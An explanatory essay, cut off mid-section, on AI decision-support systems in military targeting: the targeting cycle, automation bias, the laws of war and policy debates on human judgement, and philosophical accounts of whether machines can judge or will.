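# Human judgement and responsibility in military decision-support systems

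## What do military decision-support systems do?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and interprets data, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use it for maintenance, supply and personnel as well as for combat. The contested uses are those that lead towards an attack, such as finding possible targets, identifying them, estimating which civilians an explosion would reach, and suggesting which aircraft to send. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, compares these systems with everyday software such as a navigation app, which collects traffic data and proposes a route that the driver may ignore.

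Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, but the two can share most of their code. A program that recognises tanks in video can draw a box on an analyst's screen or guide a missile, and the ICRC report predicts that both kinds of system will use the same recognition and planning tools. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that this focus has drawn attention away from software used earlier in the targeting process, which may have more influence on who gets attacked. They cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

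### From decision trees to language models

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s. The early ones relied on decision trees, branching sequences of questions that programmers wrote by hand and gradually enriched with specialist knowledge. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input. A simple example is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and anyone who knows the formula can check the answer. But somebody has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it, and some systems of the 1980s accumulated so many rules that they became impossible to maintain. Speed was already an attraction. The ICRC report cites an experiment that Rasch, Kott and Forbus published in 2003, in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes.

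Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples. Developers label the examples with the desired answers, and the software adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit them. To recognise a missile, the system measures how closely an object resembles the things labelled "missile" in its training data. This approach handles problems for which nobody could write adequate rules, but similar inputs may yield different outputs, users often cannot tell why the system produced a given answer, and testing may not reveal how it will fail. War makes these problems worse, because an enemy who changes tactics or sets out decoys makes the training data obsolete.

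Large language models, which are trained on very broad collections of text, are the newest layer. They summarise reports, draft briefings and let an analyst question a database in ordinary English. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, reports one American official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. The official is anonymous and the figures come with no method, so they are better evidence of what users believe than of the actual gains.

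The outputs of these systems have changed along with the techniques. Older tools mostly described things, for example by identifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while newer ones also make predictions and recommend actions. In an example from the ICRC report, a system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. This message combines a classification, a threat assessment and a recommended action, with only one confidence figure for all three.

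Four systems recur in the debate. The Maven Smart System is an American platform, built mainly by Palantir, that shows sensor data, possible targets and available weapons on one map. Delta is a battlefield-management platform that Ukraine's defence ministry created with NATO partners. Gospel is an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, also Israeli, is a database that scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat, using phone records, social-media connections and changes of address. Wood and colleagues note that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

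### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It may take weeks for a planned attack on a fixed site, minutes for a target that has just appeared, and seconds in air defence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. The soldiers practised finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out those they could not lawfully attack, prioritising the rest, assigning them to firing units, and firing. Analysts then examined the damage.

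Finding begins with data fusion, the matching of information from different sensors. A radar may pick up an unfamiliar shape on a road, and a camera image of the same spot may show that it is a truck. In 2024 the Maven system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. According to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data before such tools existed. The software now does much of this work and flags objects that may merit attention. Users choose which algorithms to run on the data and review the results.

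To identify an object, the software compares its shape, heat or radio emissions with known types of target, or looks for departures from what is normal in an area. To identify people, it may analyse their contacts. Someone who receives far more calls than anyone else in a group of suspected fighters might be their leader, or might have an innocent reason for receiving them. The analyst's task is to confirm or reject the software's identification. Locating a target means fixing its coordinates and, if it moves, following it from one camera's view into the next. This work is tedious for people and well suited to machines, provided that the software does not mistake one white van for another.

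The filtering step removes whatever the force may not attack. Maven's display has marked potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. Other programs estimate collateral damage, the harm an attack would do to civilians and their property. The user enters the weapon, how it will arrive, the type of target and the civilians or civilian buildings nearby, and the program returns a score. In many armed forces, the commander must seek a superior's approval if the score exceeds a set threshold. According to the US military's instructions, traditional versions of these tools cannot always account for a changing scene, and an estimate may miss a car that drives past at the moment of impact. Under the laws of war, people must still determine whether the target is lawful.

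Ranking and assignment are the tasks closest to mathematics. Zhou and Greipl (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, an article for the ICRC's law and policy blog, that AI performs well when someone can translate the goal into a mathematical problem, and they give the choice of weapon as an example. Maven compares the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and proposes a ranked list. Other tools simulate how the enemy would respond. A person picks from the list, but people also shape it beforehand by deciding what makes one target more urgent than another.

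For the strike itself, the software carries the request up the chain of command and the order back down to the firing unit. Sensors keep monitoring the target so that someone can call off the attack if civilians arrive. Afterwards, analysts use the sensor feeds to judge whether the weapon destroyed the target and whether it hurt anyone else. They may recommend a second strike or an investigation.

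Each step inherits the errors of the previous one. If a mapping tool puts a clinic in the wrong place, the no-strike zone, the damage estimate and the choice of weapon will all be wrong, even if every later program works as intended. Human checks between steps can catch such errors, but faster systems tend to have fewer checks. In the exercises that Probasco describes, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one from the Iraq war with more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Shared evenly among 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds for each decision. The comparison with Iraq is about efficiency in exercises and doesn't show how accurate the smaller cell would be against an enemy who hides.

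### A lorry, a score and four minutes

In a hypothetical case, a system flags a lorry as a hostile missile launcher, with a score of 92%. Civilians live nearby, and the commander has four minutes to decide.

The single choice on the screen, to approve or reject, involves at least four judgements, and the software affects each one differently.

The commander has to judge what the object is. The score reflects how closely the lorry resembles the launchers the model was trained to recognise. It can be trusted as a probability only if someone has compared past scores, in similar conditions, with what the objects turned out to be. A flag is also less reliable when launchers are rare. If the 92% were instead the share of real launchers that the software detects, and the software also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary lorries, it would produce about ten false alarms in a district with one launcher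 and a thousand ordinary lorries. A flagged lorry would then be the launcher about one time in twelve. A second camera angle, or an officer who knows that a local drilling firm uses similar vehicles, could help the commander more than a more precise score.

The commander must then decide whether the object is a lawful target. A correct label does not settle this, because an object's legal status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. If the target is lawful, the commander still has to judge whether the expected harm to people nearby is acceptable given what the strike would achieve. Software can estimate how many houses the blast would reach, but Zhou and Greipl hold that nobody can convert that judgement into a formula. The numerical thresholds for civilian harm that armed forces already use in collateral damage procedures mostly determine who must approve a strike. The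 person who approves it still has to weigh the harm against the strike's expected benefit.

Finally, the commander must judge whether to strike at all. A lawful attack with tolerable harm can still be a bad idea. The lorry might soon drive onto an empty road, or the missile might be needed more elsewhere. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may use weapons, narrow the options, but the commander must still choose among those left.

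In all four places, judgement means working out what a particular situation is and what to do in it when no rule settles the answer. Will is the capacity to set or adopt a goal and commit to acting on it. A commander who has reached a view on every question above must still resolve to fire or to hold fire. Responsibility means being the person others can rightly call to account for an act, and praise or blame for it. If the lorry turns out to have belonged to the drilling firm, the families will want to know who is responsible.

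The four minutes matter because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Zhou and Greipl consider this bias particularly acute under pressure, when people have little time to cross-check or challenge the output. They warn that someone may launch an attack based on the output without assessing whether the attack is lawful.

### Assisting and replacing

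Their rule is that outputs may inform human judgement in such decisions but must not replace it. A system assists if a person still forms the judgement, and replaces that judgement if the person only passes on the output. Nobody can tell which has happened from the software or from a log of who pressed the button. Imagine two commanders who use the same system and both approve the strike after three minutes. The system has assisted the first, who asked for another view of the lorry, saw the launch tubes, checked which houses were occupied, and would have refused if any of these checks had turned out differently. It has replaced the judgement of the second, who saw only "92%" and an acceptable damage score. For a similar reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "decision support" but do not assume that the systems do support the people who use them.

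In the ICRC report, Holland Michel insists that a person who does exactly what the system proposes has still made a decision. That seems formally right, and it stops people from shifting the blame to a computer. Yet he also argues that a sufficiently complex system reduces the decision to whether to trust its output. That trust can be well founded if the system has a good record in similar conditions, but it is still a judgement about the system, and it is the only judgement the second commander has made.

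Most real cases probably fall between those of the two commanders. A careful officer might think hard about the families next door but take the identification and the coordinates as given. The system has then helped with the judgement about the families but replaced the one about the target. Some of this replacement is unavoidable, since nobody can recheck 179 data sources in four minutes.

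## What do law and policy require of human judgement?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who attack, whatever tools they use. Someone reading a score off a screen has the same duties as someone looking through binoculars. Since 2012 governments have added directives, declarations and draft rules about the machines themselves. These apply to decision-support software only if the drafters included it, and several drafters were thinking only of weapons.

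### The duties of an attacker

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it, but its core rules bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barn full of shells is a military objective, but may stop being one once the shells have gone. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker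 should expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57, on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

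Anna Greipl notes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is one of the few provisions of international humanitarian law that evidently presuppose a human decision-maker. Elsewhere, lawyers mostly assume that a human decides, which the drafters in 1977 had little reason to state explicitly.

Of these duties, proportionality is the hardest to hand to a machine, because it requires evaluating things that have no common unit of measurement, such as the lives of a family and the value of destroying a bridge. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give civilian harm and military advantage the same relative weight, and it adopted the standard of a "reasonable military commander". The tribunal's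 judges used a similar test in the Galić case in 2003, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Proportionality under this test depends on what the attacker had reason to expect, so the actual number of casualties doesn't settle the question.

A defence ministry could write a formula, such as no more than five expected civilian deaths in an attack on a missile launcher, but it would only record how somebody weighed civilian lives against a launcher before the case arose.

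### The Red Cross argument

In observations it published with Holland Michel's report, the ICRC holds that "technical indicators can never substitute human, legally mandated judgements", for example about the lawfulness of a target. Its reasoning is partly that only people can comply with the law or answer for breaking it, so neither the duty nor the responsibility can pass to a program. It also points out that attackers must assess information from all available sources. A commander who relies solely on one system's output to decide that an object is a military objective is therefore unlikely to have met this obligation.

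The remaining reasons concern the system's effect on the user. One is Holland Michel's point that the user's decision may shrink to whether to trust the output. The ICRC also worries that the output may rest on assumptions that even a user willing to look for them may be unable to detect, for example that anyone carrying a rifle is a fighter, when some are police officers. Speed makes this worse, and the ICRC cites 2016 US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties to support "tactical patience", which means slowing down to learn more before firing.

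These reasons are not equally strong. Accountability requires some person to answer for the attack, but an officer can answer for deciding to trust an instrument, as gunners do with a rangefinder. A commander could seemingly satisfy the point about sources by consulting two independent programs and thinking no further. The position rests mainly on the content of the legal questions, since no sensor measures whether expected harm is excessive. Verifying a target is a more factual matter, and if software identifies launchers better than tired analysts do, the duty to do everything feasible may even oblige a commander to use it. The ICRC accepts that software can inform such decisions and may help people comply with the law. Its reading carries weight among lawyers, but states make the law, and no treaty contains the sentence about technical indicators.

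Greipl adds that a system can influence a legal classification without displaying one. Her example is software meant to detect threats from the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability whose gait was missing from the training data, and a user who already expects a threat is likely to miss the error. She doubts that time limits and similar checks on the user will be enough, because the mistaken assumption entered the system during development.

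### Directives and principles

The best-known policy text is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Because this requirement concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if nobody exercises that judgement in practice. A separate clause requires operators to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

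The directive covers weapon systems. It also covers some decision support, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank those already selected. A stand-alone platform such as Maven, whose users pass coordinates to a separate gun crew, doesn't obviously fall under the directive.

Broader texts cover all military AI, including decision support. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles commit its personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. NATO adopted nearly the same words in 2021, added that "clear human responsibility shall apply", and kept the principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed,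 is voluntary. It says states "should" train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

In all three, the judgement is about whether to build the software, field it or use it here. An officer who carefully chose a well-tested program could satisfy all three and still accept everything it proposed about the lorry.

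American policy is changing. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president told the armed forces and security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), published by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. By 27 September, after the deadline, the Pentagon had published no update, so the 2023 wording was still the public standard. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been creating a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it.

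### The Geneva talks

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, decide by consensus. They asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under the GGE's provisional draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that LAWS comply with international law. States "should ensure" this judgement and control through measures such as limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. The draft also called for a human to assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".

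The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Yu relays a Washington Post account of the last 15 hours, based on anonymous sources. In that account, American and Russian diplomats led the removal of provisions on ethical considerations, a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, and a requirement that a human review AI-selected military targets before an attack. The Post observed that the deleted clauses resembled those in the Pentagon's own directive. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's delegate complaining that important paragraphs had been lost and that "a few delegations" had made late changes. This public complaint makes the deletions fairly certain, but the claim about who led them still depends on the Post's sources.

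The key phrase had also changed by the final negotiations, when delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the older order, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control.

All of this concerns weapons. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this definition might cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that only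 sends data to a missile battery. The adopted wording requires only that they operate together. Read literally, it could include a sensor network or an analysis program that can feed data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to give that program the legal review Protocol I requires for new weapons. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

The ICRC (2026) urged states to open treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats as evidence of broad support for international controls. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference, which ended on 21 November, only gave the experts a mandate to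 work out an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states put off deciding whether it will be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). As of December 2026, the September text has diplomatic weight but no legal force of its own.

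### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark but did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in 2024, the White House put in writing that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

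Bessent's version would be unusually broad, since "military decisions" include those that people make with decision-support software. It also has the weakest verb of any formula here, because someone who presses "approve" without reading the screen still counts as "involved".

### Judgement or approval?

None of these texts defines judgement. Article 57 comes closest, because verifying, choosing and refraining are things a person either did or failed to do. The ICRC describes conditions for judgement. Users must be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source and disregard it, and they must have time to think. These conditions are worth having, but a user who has them all may still accept the output without scrutiny.

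The United States drew the clearest distinction between control and judgement in a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. The directive does not make this distinction so explicitly.

The same paper defends the word "appropriate" on the ground that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The argument is persuasive. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the judgement has to come earlier, in the decision to switch the defences on. Planners of a strike on a bunker may have weeks. A single required procedure would be either impossible for the crew or far too lax for the planners. Turkey took a similar position in September. According to the United Nations transcript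 of the closing session, its delegate stated that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase. Russia wants each state to decide which forms of control to use.

Others think this flexibility makes the duty meaningless. If each government decides what is appropriate, outsiders can hardly ever show that one fell short. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. There is also disagreement about when judgement takes place. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces questions from the chair of the talks, including whether people can exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, an officer who sets the search area and the type of target in the morning has already exercised judgement over an attack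 at noon. The equivalent in decision support is the official who sets the score above which a lorry appears on the screen.

The defenders are right that the amount of judgement should be left open, but less convincing about leaving its nature open too. Words like "feasible" and "reasonable" are just as open, but courts and military investigators apply them to particular attacks, which makes their meaning more definite over time. No such body applies "appropriate levels of human judgment" to individual approvals. Drafters could leave the amount open and still set a minimum, for instance that the person who approves a strike must be able to give a reason, beyond the system's flag, for believing the target is military. A ship's crew facing a missile would need an exception, or a version of the rule that applied when they switched the system on.

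### The lorry again

Under Article 57, the commander who asked for another view of the lorry and checked the houses has verified the target and weighed the harm as far as four minutes allowed, and may have acted lawfully even if the lorry proved to belong to the drilling firm. The commander who saw only "92%" and an acceptable damage score has probably breached the duty to verify, whether or not the lorry was a launcher.

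The law sets no numerical threshold for how sure either must be. In cases of doubt, Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian, and it applies a similar presumption to objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. It is debatable whether a lorry counts as such an object and how much doubt a 92% score leaves, particularly if nobody has checked what the score means. If no second camera is available, the commander may decide on the information at hand, but doing what is "feasible" can also mean waiting if the launcher shows no sign of firing.

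The policy texts distinguish less clearly between the two commanders. The Pentagon's directive hardly applies to the software if the flag appears on a stand-alone map and a gun crew fires the shell. It does apply if the flag appears on the control screen of an armed drone, but a display with the evidence and a "reject" button arguably allows either commander to exercise judgement. Both commanders were also "involved" in Bessent's sense, and under the Political Declaration their government should have trained both to distrust a bare percentage.

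The UN definition gives the oddest result. The chair insisted in September that what matters is what a system can do. If the software, the drone and its missile could complete the attack with the approval step switched off, the combination would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when the commander makes the decision. If it couldn't, the Geneva text doesn't apply, however little thought the commander gives to the approval.

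## What are reasoning and will, and can machines have them?

Suppose both commanders fire at the lorry and it really is a launcher. Even then, only the commander who checked seems to have judged anything. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what judging and choosing consist of, and their answers lead to different views of when a machine stops assisting a commander's judgement and starts replacing it.

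### Thinking truly and wanting rightly

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says three things in the soul control action and truth: sensation, reason and desire. Sensation alone starts no action, and intellect "moves nothing" until it aims at some end. Action begins with choice, which he describes as desire joined to reasoning about how to reach an end. For a choice to be good, the reasoning must be true, the desire must be right, and the two must agree. An officer who correctly identifies a launcher but fires out of revenge has the wrong desire, while one who wants to protect a town but hits a drilling firm's lorry by mistake has reasoned falsely.

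Aristotle uses the word *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, for getting both reasoning and will right. It is the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. He distinguishes it from craft because a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at the craft than one who makes it through ignorance, while a person who acts badly on purpose is worse. He also distinguishes it from cleverness, because a bad person can correctly calculate how to get what he wants. A planning program that found the best route to any goal would be clever in this sense but would not have practical wisdom.

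Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thought that a young man could be a fine mathematician but could hardly be practically wise, because people learn particulars only through experience. The officer who knows which vehicles the local drilling firm uses has this kind of knowledge.

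Aristotle says that pleasure and pain distort people's judgement about what to do, though not about triangles, so a program that feels no fear or fatigue would seem to have an advantage. But he also denies that someone has deliberated well if they reach the right answer through a false step. If a model flags a real launcher because the launchers in its training photographs mostly stood on mud, it has reached the correct output through bad reasoning.

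In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas put these ideas in sequence. A person compares the options and reaches a judgement through reason, chooses through the will, and then acts. The intellect aims at what is true and the will at what is good. Comparing options is a separate act that comes before choosing, so even a good ranked list of targets is not yet a choice. Choice also concerns means rather than ends. A physician, as a physician, does not choose whether to aim at health, though someone with wider duties might. Similarly, a battery commander may take the destruction of launchers as given, while the campaign's planners have to choose it.

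Aquinas came close to discussing machines. An objector describes a hound following a stag to a place where three roads meet. The hound smells nothing on two of the roads and runs down the third without sniffing it, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas compares the hound to an arrow, which flies straight at the target as if reason directed it, although the reason is the archer's. He says the same of clocks and "all engines put together by the art of man".

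On Aquinas's view, targeting software displays the order that its designers gave it. Part of his evidence is that animals of one kind always act alike, which fits learning systems badly. Two models trained on different data may rank the same lorry differently, and their designers may be unable to predict how. But Aquinas requires more than varied behaviour for freedom. *De veritate*, another of his works, places the root of freedom in the ability to judge one's own judgement, which requires reason to reflect on its own act and on the standards it is using. Software can attach a reliability estimate to its output or check a draft answer against a standard. It is hard to settle from the outputs whether this is reflection or only a more elaborate result of the order its designers gave it.

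On this account, a machine can do much of the perceiving in the lorry case, such as finding the vehicle and comparing its shape with known launchers. It can also prepare the deliberation by estimating damage and listing weapons, and carry out the strike once someone has chosen it. The commander still has to judge whether firing here would be good and choose whether to fire. Someone who merely passes on "92%" still performs an act of will in pressing the button, but bases it only on the machine's recommendation.

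### Rules need someone to apply them

Immanuel Kant noticed that knowing a rule is not enough to apply it. An army may order its officers to attack only military objectives, but an officer still has to recognise that a particular lorry is one. A second rule might help, such as that vehicles with launch tubes are military objectives. The officer then has to recognise that the shapes under the tarpaulin are launch tubes, and any rule for doing that would also have to be applied. At some point, somebody has to see that the case fits without using another rule. Kant called this ability judgement and thought that people could practise it but not learn it from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules in the textbook and still apply them to the wrong cases.

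This regress rules out less than it seems to. A thermostat needs no rule for applying its rule, because its circuit closes at a certain temperature. A trained image classifier also labels pictures without using a written definition. Kant thought the great use of examples was to sharpen judgement, which rather resembles how developers train such a classifier. A Kantian can still object that producing the right label is different from recognising that it is right. Someone who recognises a launcher takes the identification to be correct, can give grounds for it, and will withdraw it if the grounds fail. The objection is about understanding, and a classifier could in principle match the officer's accuracy and still be open to it.

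Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. People drift into it because it is comfortable. His examples are a book that thinks for me, a pastor who acts as my conscience and a physician who prescribes my diet. A targeting display could play the same role. In his moral philosophy, autonomy means something stricter, a will that gives itself the law it acts on. Under either idea, a person who fired cannot give "the system recommended it" as their final reason.

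The same essay is hard to use against military software, because Kant exempts soldiers on duty. He lets a scholar criticise the army in print, but says an officer under orders "must obey", because some public business needs people to act as passive parts of a machine. If a general ordered a battery to fire at everything scoring above 90%, Kant would apparently let its commander object only afterwards, in print. The exemption applies less well to the lorry case, where nobody has ordered the strike and the commander has been left to decide. Kant also thinks there are limits to what a post can demand, since he says a pastor who found the church's doctrine contrary to the heart of religion would have to resign.

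A Kantian would let the machine supply evidence, retrieve the rules and propose how they apply, but would require the commander to see that the case fits the rule and to adopt the decision as their own. Presumably this allows some reliance on experts, if the commander has grounds for relying on the particular expert in the particular case.

### Finding means to given ends

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but cannot by itself set a goal or move anyone to act. Goals come from the passions, meaning what people want, fear and care about. On this view, a decision results from inference about the facts and the pull of various desires, and once both are fixed, judgement adds nothing further.

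Decision theory expresses this kind of reasoning in numbers. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) describe an agent that builds a model of its surroundings and copies it once for each action it might take. In each copy, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, or utility, and adds up the results. It then performs the action with the highest total. In their example, someone thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. A wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5, so walking has an expected utility of (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and taking the bus is better if its expected utility is higher. Adlam and colleagues call this an idealisation, since people seldom calculate so precisely, but think it roughly describes many decisions.

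Suppose that, for the lorry, holding fire scores zero, destroying a launcher scores +10 after subtracting the expected harm to the neighbours, and destroying a drilling lorry scores −30. If the chance that the lorry is a launcher really is 92%, firing scores (0.92 × 10) − (0.08 × 30) = 6.8, which is better than holding fire. The break-even point is 75%. At one chance in twelve, as in the district with a single launcher, firing scores about −27. If killing the drillers is instead valued at −150, firing scores −2.8 even at 92%, so holding fire scores higher. Better cameras would improve the probability estimate, but they could not show whether −30 or −150 is the right value.

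Hume's account is the most permissive of the three. Under it, a machine may make all the inferences and also choose the action, provided that people have supplied the values, which they can do months in advance. A follower of Hume could still object to a particular system because its probabilities are wrong or its values are not the ones people hold.

Whether the machine wants anything depends on what a desire is. A program with a numerical objective has a desire if a desire is whatever drives a system towards an outcome. But if the outcome must also matter to whoever wants it, the program may have no will, and its objective may only express someone else's.

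### Can moral judgement be written down?

Using military drones as an example, Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could, even in principle, make wise judgement calls in Aristotle's sense. The best-known argument that it could not starts from a paper that does not discuss computers.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, defends Aristotle's view that good people do not act on principles they could, even in theory, write out. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than gentleness, because sometimes a third person's rights matter more than sparing somebody's feelings. So nobody can be fully kind without also being fair and, by the same reasoning, having the other virtues. McDowell concludes that these apparently separate traits are a single sensitivity to what situations require.

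McDowell thinks it quite implausible that rules could capture this sensitivity in any adult moral outlook. If they could, each good decision would follow by deduction from a principle and a fact. However subtle the rules, their author will meet cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong, even though the author has not changed their mind. Nor can anyone rank moral concerns in advance for every situation. When several concerns bear on a case, the good person sees one fact as the salient one and acts on it.

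An officer who wrote a rule for striking launchers, with a fixed limit on civilian deaths, would probably not want it applied to a crew that had just climbed down to pull children out of a burning house. The officer could add an exception for rescuers, but it would fail if another crew pretended to be rescuers. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that computers can only follow rules, so if no set of rules captures moral judgement, no computer can exercise it.

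The claim that morality resists codification is open to dispute. Perhaps moral principles only identify considerations that count for or against an act, other things being equal. A code could then list these considerations without claiming to settle every case. McDowell resists this partly because he thinks that virtue silences some considerations instead of outweighing them. For a courageous person in the right circumstances, danger is no reason at all to run, rather than a reason that duty outweighs. Someone who thinks that the danger always keeps some weight has less reason to expect codification to fail.

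Machine learning challenges the added premise more directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an experimental system that learned to make moral judgements from a large collection of people's judgements, without a list of moral rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports that several researchers have combined virtue ethics with machine learning, since both emphasise development through experience. A trained network is still a program, and its millions of numerical settings are a kind of code, but nobody wrote that code as a set of principles or can state it as one. If "uncodifiable" means that people cannot state the principle, a network might have the sensitivity anyway. If it means that no computation could produce the right judgements, McDowell has not shown that, and the claim would raise the question of how brains produce them.

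McDowell borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit both what the teacher meant and whatever the pupil was doing. People normally continue such series in the same way, and learn moral concepts from a few cases, because they share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of which things are alike. A network that shares none of this could agree with officers on every past case and still judge the next one differently, and an enemy may have arranged that case.

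Evidence about people is also finite, and an officer may also go wrong in a case unlike any before. A network trained on a very large amount of human writing may have absorbed much of the human sense of which cases are alike without living a human life, but how far it has done so needs to be tested for each kind of case. The uncodifiability argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence from unfamiliar situations, but it does not prove that machines can never judge.

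*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a different complaint from Delphi's critics, that averaging many people's moral judgements tends to reproduce the majority view, which may be mistaken. This is true, but officers also absorb the majority views of their societies. Delphi is also an old system, so its errors are weak evidence about current systems.

### Putting the weights on record

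Even if no code is complete, an incomplete one might be better than what armies have. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes roughly this argument in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026. In 2014 he chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, but he has since changed his mind.

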